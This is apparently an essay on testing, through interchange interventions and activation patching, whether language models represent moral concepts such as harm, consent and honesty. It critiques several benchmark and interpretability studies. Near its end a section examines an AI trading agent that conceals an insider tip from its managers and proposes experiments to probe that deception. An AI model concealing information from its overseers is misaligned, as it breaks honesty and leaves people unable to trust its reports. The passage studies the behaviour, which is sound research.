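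In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. The work will improve the facilities but close a popular recreation area for a while, which will upset residents. In the evitable version, the area closes only if Noor renovates the park, but in the inevitable version it would close anyway "because of a city mandate for construction". The rest of the text is identical. The refugee camp scenario has the same contrast, with the rebels' planned attack making the deaths inevitable.

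Even the two stories in this pair differ in more than one way. A city mandate makes the closure inevitable, but it also suggests that a public authority has approved it, which might make the renovation seem more acceptable. Replacing the mandate with a flood that is about to close the park would avoid this problem.

The label "means" is also doubtful. Both versions present the harm as a means to better facilities, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the park. The renovation would go just as well if they were all away on holiday. The disappointment therefore looks like a side effect, though the closure itself may be a means.

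GPT-4, too, couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when writing both versions at once, so Fränken and colleagues generated them separately and had people supervise that step. As a result, a means story and its side-effect partner may differ in other details. Evitable and inevitable versions don't have this problem, because they come from the same text.

### What people made of the stories

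Fränken and colleagues tested ten of the 50 scenarios on people. First, 80 participants rated how bad the harms were and how good the benefits were. The ratings showed no credible difference between means and side-effect versions, which makes it less likely that people judged the two versions differently just because one contained a worse harm.

Then 100 participants rated whether the character's behaviour was permissible and whether she intended the harm. The researchers used only the milder harms, since severe ones can drown out everything else. Each of the 80 stories received 20 ratings. The table gives the estimated differences, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

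| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| act minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

The first two rows match the researchers' predictions, though they describe the effects as rather weak. For the third, they predicted that people would find acts less permissible than omissions, and they report no credible effect in the text. But the interval for permissibility excludes zero, which was their own criterion for a credible effect, and participants found acts slightly *more* permissible.

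I would not conclude from this that people object more to omissions, because the edit adds a second person as well as changing what Noor does. In the omission story, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't stop it. Fränken and colleagues suggest that the extra person is one reason for their weak effects. They also suspect that some readers of the evitable version assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make the closure inevitable.

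They also gave the stories to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose answers followed the human pattern for the first two factors. Both models are from 2023, so these results are out of date. The human ratings are still useful, but they cover only 80 of the 400 stories.

### Rewriting real posts

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) started from 2,939 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models from 2024 and 2025 judged who was at fault:

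| Kind of edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| surface | add a sentence about the warm weather | 7.5% |
| persuasion | add that most people say the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| point of view | retell the post in the third person | 24.3% |

The surface and point-of-view edits were meant to preserve everything morally relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% of verdicts changed by surface edits as noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of the original posts. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. A post counts towards the 8.3% if any of three runs gave a different verdict, whereas each edited post was run only once and compared with the majority verdict. If a model departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs, about 14% of posts will show a disagreement across three runs, but a fourth run will differ from the majority only about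 6% of the time. The 7.5% is therefore probably more than noise. For GPT-4.1, surface edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, even though only 3.9% of posts showed any disagreement across runs.

The 24.3% is well above the noise, but the point of view may not account for all of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tailored the question to the format of the story, and their third-person prompts use different answer labels. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict was enough to change 22.8% of verdicts. Experimenters running swaps should therefore use the same question and labels for every story.

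### An audit that 94% passed

Two reviewers checked 100 of the nearly 30,000 rewritten posts, answering five yes-or-no questions about each. They agreed that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94 received an overall pass from both reviewers.

The detailed results are less reassuring. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 edits and the other in 8, and they gave the same answer for only 75 of the 100. Those figures imply that between them the reviewers flagged 26 edits, only one of which both flagged. Their agreement on this question was no better than chance (κ = −0.04). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that this statistic can be misleading when one answer is rare, and describe the disagreements as minor, such as a shift in tone. But since the two reviewers noticed almost entirely different changes, a third would probably find more.

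Some of their published examples also seem to change more than their labels suggest. One surface edit removes the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where those facts may well matter. A third-person edit turns "my ex" into "their partner" and removes the word "he". In both cases, at least three of the four models changed their verdict. These are hand-picked examples of unstable verdicts, so we can't use them to judge how common the problem is. The researchers acknowledge that changing the point of view can alter how readers see a character's agency, intentions and distance from the other characters.

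### Ninety-nine points

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found a much larger effect in simulated jobs. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review before intervening. They wrote each of three scenarios in five wordings, meant to preserve every number and every morally relevant feature, and ran each wording 100 times at each of five levels of severity. In the worst case among nine models, changing the wording at the same severity changed the share of runs in which the model took the action in question by 99 percentage points.

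The result from Libert and colleagues is the maximum over many comparisons, so it isn't typical. A small difference in meaning could also produce it. A model that intervenes whenever a leak seems urgent enough could go from never acting to always acting if one wording made the leak sound slightly more urgent. Libert and colleagues blame the models, and they may be right, but the result doesn't show whether the model was erratic or the paraphrase changed something relevant. Giving the same wordings to people would help distinguish the two.

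Their severity edits also vary in quality. In a scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, the price rises from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, an edit that can be made by changing only a number. The chemical leak goes from a contained breach to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, which adds animals and children as well as more harm.

A third kind of edit in the study is promising for contested concepts. It adds one fact, such as a manager's permission to intervene, which resolves the dilemma because everyone involved then favours the same action. Few people would dispute the label for such a story, but it doesn't test the hard cases.

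### Edits that are supposed to matter

Sauter and Schirmer used GPT-4o and a manual review to produce variations on 302 dilemmas, with edits meant to change the answer. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another describes the hostages' screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

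Most of the average shifts across 22 models were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, added consequences shifted answers by 8.3 points, emotional detail by 10.5 and a personal relationship by 12.2, but the models usually responded most to the consequences.

The variations were supposed to keep the outcomes fixed, but the original story includes nothing about further crimes. Preventing them is an extra reason to kill the leader, so the models may have been responding to a new fact. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they have no control edits, meaning changes that shouldn't affect the verdict. Random noise is unlikely to explain such a consistent shift, because it would push verdicts both ways and mostly cancel out. But without testing a neutral sentence of similar length, we can't tell how much of the shift any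 added sentence would have caused.

An automatic check measured how similar each neutrally reworded base dilemma was to its original. The average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for randomly matched dilemmas. This check would catch a rewrite that told a different story. It would be much less likely to catch a change from "she signed after he explained the risks" to "she signed before he explained the risks", although this edit could determine whether she gave informed consent.

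### What a check has to catch

A fault in one pair may produce a few wrong labels, but a fault repeated in every pair is worse because distributed alignment search learns whatever the pairs have in common. For example, if every inevitable harm comes with an official order, the learned direction may represent official approval instead of inevitability, and it will still score well on new pairs with the same fault.

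In the city mandate example, the edit changes a second factor. The Reddit audit suggests that a general question such as "Is the core conflict the same?" is unlikely to reveal this. Showing each rater only one version and asking about specific features is better, such as how bad the harm was, whether anyone had authority to approve it, and what the character knew. The answers should differ only for the feature the experimenter meant to change. She can't ask about everything, so she should start with the features that are important in rival theories.

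Cue words are harder to avoid. Stories about coercion tend to contain words like "threatened", and a network could respond to the word rather than to whether anyone was coerced. Framing can also affect verdicts when the events stay the same. In the Reddit study, adding a sentence in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 points. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reduces the problem of cue words by using 80 pairs whose versions differ only in a neutral word, such as "with" and "without" or "before" and "after". The experimenter can also put the cue word in a part of the story where it shouldn't matter, such as the description of a film playing in a waiting room.

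Readers also fill in facts that the story leaves out, and they may fill them in differently. Sauter and Schirmer told their participants not to assume anything unstated, but an instruction can't guarantee this. The experimenter can ask readers afterwards what they assumed, such as whether the park would have closed if Noor had done nothing. If a third of them say yes, the experimenter should add a sentence that states whether it would have, or stop treating the closure as avoidable.

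All these checks can miss the last fault if the raters share the writer's theory. If an experimenter and her colleagues all accept the textbook model of consent, they will agree that Frank's lie made Ellen's consent invalid, though most of Sommers's participants did not think so. The experimenter could mistake this agreement for evidence that her pair of stories is sound, when it shows only that she and her colleagues apply the same definition. She needs raters from outside her field who don't know what each pair is meant to show.

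Using language models instead of human annotators to check pairs costs less, but the models can accept pairs that people would reject. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the models as a group would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the human annotators rejected, even though the models agreed with one another more than the annotators did.

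## What interventions on trained networks have found

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run a full interchange intervention test on a causal model of harm, consent or honesty. The closest success concerns belief, which a model of deception also needs to include. Researchers have found parts of networks that influence moral judgements, but they haven't tested an explicit model of what those parts compute.

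### What Bob believes is in the bottle

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested how language models track what characters in a story know. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to answer a question about what one of them believes is in the bottle or the cup.

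The stories come from four templates, with lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 things to put in them. The researchers could change each of these without disturbing the rest of the story. This wasn't possible with BigToM, an existing set of stories about belief. In one of its stories, opening a gate releases a flood, so if the gate is changed to stay closed, the flood in the next sentence makes no sense.

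The prompt also specifies that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the network should otherwise answer "unknown". In real life, Carla might guess that a bottle in a busy restaurant contains beer, but the instructions rule this out, so nobody can dispute the labels. An experimenter could likewise state the textbook conditions for consent in the prompt. This would test how the network applies a rule it has been given, which may differ from how it judges consent without one.

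The high-level model is explicit and has several variables. It numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance, so Bob, the bottle and the beer are each 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each 2. Let c be the number of the character in the question and o the number of the container. The model first works out P, the number of the right drink, and then looks up the drink:

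P = c if c = o, and otherwise P has no value
Answer = drink number P, or "unknown" if P has no value

Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. In the first, the network keeps one copy of the character's and container's numbers at the word for the drink and sends another copy to the end of the prompt. When the two copies match, attention heads fetch that drink's number. The second step uses this number in the same way to fetch the word for the drink.

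### A swap that produces a third answer

To see how they tested P, suppose the base is the story above and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is "coffee" and P is 2. In the source, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The answer to the same question is now "tea" and P is 1. The experimenter copies the activations at the last word of the prompt from the source into the base:

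| What the copied activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | coffee |
| P, the number of the right drink | beer |
| the drink itself | tea |

"Beer" isn't the answer to either input, just as 12 wasn't the sum of either input to the adder. In swaps of this kind in Llama-3-70B, copying any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced the "beer" answer. Copying a layer beyond 56 produced the "tea" answer in all 80 pairs. The network therefore seems to work out which drink is relevant before it retrieves its name.

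The high-level model also predicts when a swap should have no effect. If researchers exchange the numbers of the characters and containers early enough, both copies change together and still match at the same drink, so the answer should stay the same. If they also hold the activations at the drinks fixed, only one copy changes, and the network should fetch the other drink. In Llama-3-70B, the answers switched to the other drink only when the researchers held those activations fixed. This would be hard to explain if the swap had simply copied the answer.

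Other stories add a sentence saying whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations of that sentence from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't, and the network's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of Carla's drink. They think the network fetches the number of the observed character, but they say that stories with only two characters can't establish this.

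### How far the belief result extends

The researchers chose networks that were good at the task and ran these tests only on stories that the network had answered correctly. Llama-3-70B was correct on 95% of stories without a sentence about observation and 92% of stories with one, while Gemma 3 27B was correct on only 53% and 39%. The swaps gave similar results in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, although the researchers copied only whole activations in those two networks. When the stories had three characters instead of two, none of the three networks consistently solved the version with observation.

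Most of the stories also contain no false beliefs. If Bob didn't see Carla fill the cup, he has no belief about its contents, whereas deception requires the hearer to believe something untrue. BigToM does include false beliefs, and some of the same swaps worked on its stories in Llama-3-70B. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment on those stories.

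The BigToM results also complicate the proposed test for V, the validity of consent. That test trains a subspace on coerced patients and checks whether it works for deceived ones. In both sets of stories about belief, the network seemed to store the number of the right answer at the end of the prompt, but in quite different subspaces. A subspace trained on coerced patients might therefore fail on deceived ones even if the network computes V for both. Before rejecting V, the experimenter should train a second subspace on the deceived patients and see whether V can be swapped there.

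### Moral, or merely good and bad?

The studies of moral judgement start with a network's components instead of a high-level causal model. A language model completing "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong", and researchers can look for the attention heads that affect this difference. But such a head could be responding to the moral content, to good and bad of any kind, or to the word "morally".

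*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* sets out to separate these explanations. It covers 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and uses 227 pairs of short phrases:

| What the pair is about | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| morality | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
| prudence | 37 | inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
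| etiquette | 22 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| aesthetics | 24 | trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| evidence | 24 | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| no one's conduct | 40 | the harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators, who didn't know what each pair was meant to show, rated 242 candidate pairs. They chose the better version, said whether the pair involved judging anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference between the versions concerned each of the five standards. To stay in the set, a pair needed at least four annotators to choose the intended version and at least four to identify the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none). Its median moral rating also had to be at least 2 if it was a moral pair and at most 1 if it wasn't. The researchers fixed these criteria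 before collecting any ratings.

The rule removed 15 pairs, nine of them moral. The remaining moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the remaining pairs about other norms. This is good evidence that people see the difference between the groups. But because the moral pairs mix harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, the study can show whether a network handles morality separately from manners, but not whether it handles harm separately from consent.

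### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

The researchers measured a network's verdict by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones. They had already chosen ten heads in each network using a separate set of 73 moral pairs. For each pair, they ran the network on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They chose the ten heads whose effect on moral pairs most exceeded their effect on descriptive pairs.

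This is activation patching without a high-level model, and the researchers say they can't tell exactly what the heads compute.

They then tested the ten heads on the new pairs. If e is the change in the verdict caused by replacing head h on pair i, the head's share of the effect is

$$\mathrm{share}_{ih}=\frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}$$

For each pair, the shares of all the heads in a network add up to 1. The researchers divided the ten heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about the other four norms. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the heads specialize in morality.

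The researchers found no such specialization. Every phrase followed the same two opening sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad. When the phrase ended in "is morally", the ratio across the 14 networks was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). When it ended in "is", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful specialization.

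They also removed the heads' contribution by replacing it with its average. The table gives the median share of the network's preference for the better option that disappeared:

| What the network had to complete or judge | Moral pairs | Other norms | Ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| phrase ending in "is morally" | 23% | 28% | about 1% |
| phrase ending in "is" | 18% | 21% | about 1% |
| phrase ending in "is", no opening sentences | 24% | 22% | 3% |
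| a choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% | 5 to 7% |
| sentences from the ETHICS benchmark | 37 to 39% | not tested | 1 to 3% |

The last row is important because its 400 sentences came from ETHICS, an existing set of everyday scenarios that people had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and weren't written by the researchers. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the networks' scores for the two groups by more than a third.

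The result for choices is less secure than its median suggests. The ten heads mattered more than every random set tested in only six or seven of the 14 networks, depending on the kind of pair. In two networks, removing them strengthened the preference. The heads may therefore contribute more to producing words like "good" and "wrong" than to choosing between actions. The networks are also small by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether larger ones work the same way.

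### Losing a raffle

The ten heads carried about a fifth more of the effect for non-moral norms than for descriptions of things such as harvests, so they may respond partly to whether someone behaved well. To check, the researchers wrote more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. Three language models, rather than people, checked these pairs and kept 58.

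Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share for the raffle pairs as for pairs about norms. With it, their share for the raffle pairs was about halfway between their shares for pairs about norms and pairs about things. This suggests that much of the extra effect depends on whether a phrase is about a person. Losing a raffle is a misfortune that involves no wrongdoing, so this result makes it harder to identify a variable for wrongdoing in these heads.

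But two concepts can use the same heads without being the same variable. One location in the adder might hold both S and z along different directions, and one head might carry both harm and rudeness. For each network, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that separates the better moral phrases from the worse ones, and did the same for the other norms. The cosine between the two directions was 0.72 to 0.94, or angles of about 44 to 20 degrees. Adding the direction for other norms shifted moral verdicts in all 14 networks. The overlap is therefore large, though some information may be specific to morality.

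An experimenter looking for a representation of consent should expect to find this general sense of good and bad first. Suppose she trains a subspace on swaps between stories with valid and invalid consent, and tests the network on whether the surgeon did wrong. A subspace that encodes only "something bad happened" could score well. The story about a drunk surgeon with valid consent is one control, and these results suggest adding source stories in which the surgeon is merely rude or leaves an ugly scar. She should also test the network on whether the patient validly consented. A causal model with a variable for consent predicts that copying the subspace from the story about the rude surgeon won't change the answer to that question, while copying a subspace for general badness might change it to "no".

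### Three ways to mistake a component for a moral one

Before these controls, the ten heads had seemed fairly specific to moral content. On the pairs used to choose them, their share for moral pairs was 1.3 to 2.1 times their share for descriptive pairs in 13 of the 14 networks. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* identifies three errors that can produce or exaggerate such results.

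Comparing the raw effects of heads is an error because a general increase in effects can make every head look specialized. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on the original descriptive pairs, but it is unlikely that nearly the whole network specialized in morality. If a network had two heads with effects of 0.2 and 0.1 on descriptive pairs and 0.4 and 0.2 on moral pairs, both would look moral because their effects doubled, but their shares of the total effect would still be two-thirds and one-third. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive pairs. This ratio fell to 1.03 when the moral pairs were compared with pairs about other norms in the same wording.

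Another error is to word the control prompts differently. The original moral phrases ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically" or something similar. The researchers had used these prompts to find moral *features*. A feature is an entry in a large learned list, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder describes each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few such entries. In one list for Llama-3.2-1B, 91 features separated moral from neutral prompts. The researchers then exchanged the endings and measured the features' average activation:

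| | Ends in "morally" | Neutral ending |
|---|---|---|
| moral content | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| neutral content | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The original comparison, 0.150 against 0.001, made it look as if the features respond almost only to moral content. With the same ending, the comparison is 0.150 against 0.096, so content makes some difference, but the last word accounts for more of the original gap.

The new pairs confirmed this for all 14 lists of features that the researchers examined. Even a phrase about a harvest activated the features at 70 to 99% of the level for moral phrases if it ended in "morally". Without that word, moral phrases activated them at 1 to 33% of the earlier level. The networks may still have features for moral content, because the lists captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair.

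The remaining error is to test components on the same examples used to choose them. Some heads will have large effects on a particular set of pairs partly by chance, and choosing the heads with the largest effects favours these. When one analysis accounted for this selection, two ratios measuring how strongly features favoured moral content fell from about 18 and 20 to 1.9 and 1.5.

New examples don't completely solve this problem, because any two groups of pairs will divide their effects among heads a little differently. So the researchers also chose heads using pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs favoured the other moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, while heads chosen on half of the pairs about other norms favoured those norms by 1.01. An experimenter with a subspace for consent could run the same check by training another for,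 say, punctuality, and comparing how specific each is to its own subject.

### Knowing that a matter is moral

The networks distinguish morality from manners, even though they use the same heads to evaluate both. Given five examples, they completed phrases containing "is a matter of". Each of the 14 networks gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

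A simple classifier, or probe, could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time. But it did equally well with the output of ten random heads, so this result doesn't distinguish the heads that affect the verdict. The toy adder showed that a network doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can find.

To test whether the verdict depends on information that a matter is moral, the researchers removed a direction associated with words such as "morality" from the hidden states of the eight networks with up to 3 billion parameters. In seven of them, the preference for the better moral phrase fell by 2 to 11%, while the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. The effect is small but specific, and it may underestimate how much the networks rely on this information, since removing one direction doesn't necessarily remove every copy of the information.

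The researchers also wrote 23 matched sets in which the same carelessness endangers either someone else or only the person responsible. One compares driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with leaving your own unfastened. Three language models checked these sets too. The networks distinguished the two cases more strongly in their answers than in any component the researchers could identify. In 11 of 28 combinations of network and prompt, the preference for the careful action, such as fastening the belt, was reliably stronger when someone else was at risk, and it was never reliably weaker.

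These stories would suit an interchange intervention test because nobody has to make a moral judgement to set the variables. Let X be 1 if the belt is unfastened and B be 1 if it is the child's. A simple high-level model of how wrong the driver's conduct is would be

W = X(1 + B)

Copying B = 1 into a story about an adult's own unfastened belt should make the verdict harsher, but copying it into a story about a fastened belt should make no difference. If both verdicts became harsher, the copied activations might hold something like "a child is involved" that the network treats as bad in itself. The experimenter should start with a network that judges a child's unfastened belt differently from an adult's, because otherwise there is no difference for the causal model to explain.

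### Directions for care, fairness and sanctity

*Disambiguating* reviews seven earlier studies that look for moral components, only one of which compared moral content with another kind of norm. That study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Critics of the theory argue that people's moral judgements are mostly based on perceived harm.

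They started with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and a similar number about breaches of social convention. A language model wrote many of these, and people checked them. For each foundation and layer, they calculated a direction by averaging the activations for its scenarios and subtracting the average for a comparison group:

$$v=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}h_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}h_j$$

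Here A contains the scenarios about one foundation, such as care, and B contains the comparison scenarios. They then rescaled v to unit length.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions fit ordinary writing. They took Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation and measured how far the activations for those posts pointed along the directions. In the seven models without instruction tuning, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation. The researchers describe this as evidence that moral structure emerges from learning to predict text.

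The separation could be quite weak, however, because one criterion was an AUC above 0.55. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, so 0.5 is chance. The paper reports each result at the layer where the separation was largest, which tends to exaggerate the separation for the same reason as testing heads on the pairs used to choose them.

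Further training changed the directions differently across models. It made posts about care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. An alignment map that works in a base model may therefore need retraining before use on the chat version.

### Pushing on a direction

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. Using a technique called steering, they added a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of v raised the score for that foundation roughly in proportion, and subtracting it lowered the score.

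They repeated this in four models using features instead. For each foundation, they added together the ten feature directions closest to v. This sum moved the questionnaire scores more than v did in 17 of 20 cases. Some of the care features seem close to parts of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, physical suffering and emotional distress activated different features.

Steering shows that a direction can influence the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without intervention, because the experimenter chooses how strongly to steer and may create an activation that no ordinary input would produce. A swap instead copies a value that the model produced on another story. Steering also provides no counterfactual label. The experimenter can predict that the score for care will rise, but a direction that made the model agree with every question would raise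 that score too, so the scores for the other foundations matter as much.

Yu and colleagues didn't test a causal model with several variables. I think they go too far in arguing that the separate directions support a theory of several foundations over one based only on harm. Stories about betrayal and stories about disgusting meals differ in subject, so their average activations would differ even if a network judged both by how harmful they seemed. A similar problem arises in *Disambiguating*, where moral pairs about care differed from other moral pairs in up to 1,900 neurons, but the comparison couldn't separate a difference in standard from a difference in topic.

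An interchange intervention could compare the theories more directly. For example, a network might read a base story in which someone secretly eats a dead pet, label the act wrong and rate it as harmful. The experimenter would then replace the network's stored value for "harmful" with the value from a source story in which nothing bad happens. If the verdict depends only on perceived harm, it should change to "not wrong". If sanctity contributes separately, the network may still label the act wrong. As with the refugee camp, the experimenter would first have to check that the swap changes the verdict where both theories predict it should, such as in an ordinary story about injury.

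### Honest and deceptive continuations

To study honesty, researchers have patched attention heads between an honest and a deceptive continuation of the same opening text. This can locate heads that carry the difference between the two, but it doesn't test a causal model with variables for what the speaker believes and intends.

The shared opening helps by removing differences in earlier events, but it also limits what the patching can find. The activations are identical in both runs until the first word that differs, so every later difference comes from the words of the two continuations. Suppose one continuation begins "Yes, I received" and the other "No, I never received". A head that affects the next few words may be carrying an intention to mislead, or it may just be keeping the sentence consistent with "No".

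A useful control would be a pair of honest continuations that differ in the same words. In one story Alpha, the trading system, received a tip, and in another it didn't, so the honest answer is "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. If the same heads carry the difference between these two answers, they probably have more to do with affirming and denying than with deception. Shkolnikov's experiment with secret numbers also suggests that heads that matter late in a deceptive answer needn't reveal a plan formed at the start.

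It seems better to start with the hearer's knowledge than with the speaker's intention, because the belief study shows how to swap a similar variable. The stock-trading prompt could introduce two managers, Amy and Ben, only one of whom has read the message with the tip. Both versions of the prompt would then mention the message, a control that Shkolnikov's original prompts lacked.

In the base input, Amy has read the message and asks Alpha whether it received a tip. In the source input, only Ben has read it. The experimenter copies the activations for the sentence about who has read the message from the source into the base. If Alpha's answer depends on what the listener knows, this should make concealment more likely. If Ben asks the question instead, the same swap should make concealment less likely, because the copied activations come from a sentence saying that Ben has read the message.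 A network that concealed the tip more often after any change to that sentence's activations would fail the second test.

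## What a high or a low score would show

Suppose an experimenter runs a full test for consent, and a network reaches an IIA of 98% on the textbook model, V = C ∧ I ∧ U. She has chosen her pairs so that always answering "invalid" would not score 87.5%. She might conclude that the network implements the textbook model. She would need more evidence to conclude that it also has the concept of consent that people have.

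### Implementing a model and sharing a concept

An experimenter can test whether a network implements a causal model as long as the model is exact. The model could be a rule that nobody believes, such as "consent is valid if and only if the patient signed on a weekday". Everyone would agree on the labels it gives, and a network trained to follow it should pass the test.

To show that the network shares the human concept, a researcher also needs evidence that the causal model matches how people use the word. The textbook model matches poorly, since most of Sommers's participants thought that Ellen consented to sleep with Frank. A network that passed the test would be following ethics textbooks rather than ordinary usage, and one that agreed with the participants about Ellen could fail.

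Suppose an experimenter uses a causal model that predicts people's answers, including their answers to new stories. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would then show that the network reaches its verdicts by a computation that also predicts human verdicts. It wouldn't show that people reach theirs in the same way. Many algorithms give the same answers, and nobody can overwrite a human reader's stored judgement that a patient was informed to see how the verdict changes. If having a concept means only applying the word as people do, the experimenter can test for it by asking the network questions, without intervening on its internal states. If it means computing the answer as people do, she also needs evidence about how human minds work, which IIA can't provide.

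### How any network can match any algorithm

Even the claim that the network implements the model depends on the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider maps that can be any invertible function of a layer's hidden state. They prove that with such maps, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
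2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some hidden state makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. Without any swaps, the network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

These assumptions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights of unlimited precision.

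The adder shows how the proof works. In this example, a layer has two hidden numbers, the base is (1, 3, 5), and the source is (4, 5, 6).

1. Number all the inputs. Say the base is number 17 and the source is number 305. Each hidden state belongs to only one input, so the map can translate it into that input's number written twice. The base becomes (17, 17) and the source (305, 305).
2. Let the first position stand for S = x + y. Copying it from the source into the base gives (305, 17). No input produces this combination, so we are free to choose which hidden state it translates back into.
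3. Work out the counterfactual label. Input 305 has S = 9 and input 17 has z = 5, so the label is 14.
4. Pick a hidden state that makes the network answer 14, and let (305, 17) translate back into it.
5. Do the same for every other combination. There are always enough unused hidden states to give each combination its own, so the map stays invertible.

Every swap now produces the right label because we built the labels into the map. We could just as easily match the network to an algorithm that computes y + z first. Input 305 has y + z = 11 and input 17 has x = 1, so we would map (305, 17) back to a state that produces 12. Both algorithms would have an IIA of 100%, and we couldn't learn from either score how the network adds.

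The fifth assumption rules out some matches. A network that ignores deception answers some unswapped stories differently from the textbook model, so the theorem doesn't cover that pair. But the swaps are meant to distinguish rival accounts of how the network reaches the answers it gives, and the theorem covers those accounts.

### Maps for untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps built from small invertible neural networks. In a task of deciding whether two pairs of objects match, their most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights.

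They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Only the two largest models learn to complete these sentences correctly, but the non-linear maps reached almost perfect IIA at every size, even before the models had any training.

In another experiment, they knew the right answer because they had trained each network to use a particular algorithm. Let a, b and c record whether each of three pairs of objects is equal. The expressions (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) and b ∧ (a ∨ c) always agree, but they have different intermediate steps. The table gives the approximate IIA at the second layer:

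| The network computes | Kind of map | IIA for (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) | IIA for b ∧ (a ∨ c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) | linear | 100% | 75% |
| (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) | non-linear | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| b ∧ (a ∨ c) | linear | 65% | 100% |
| b ∧ (a ∨ c) | non-linear | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the algorithm in both networks, and non-linear maps identified it in neither.

### Restricting the map

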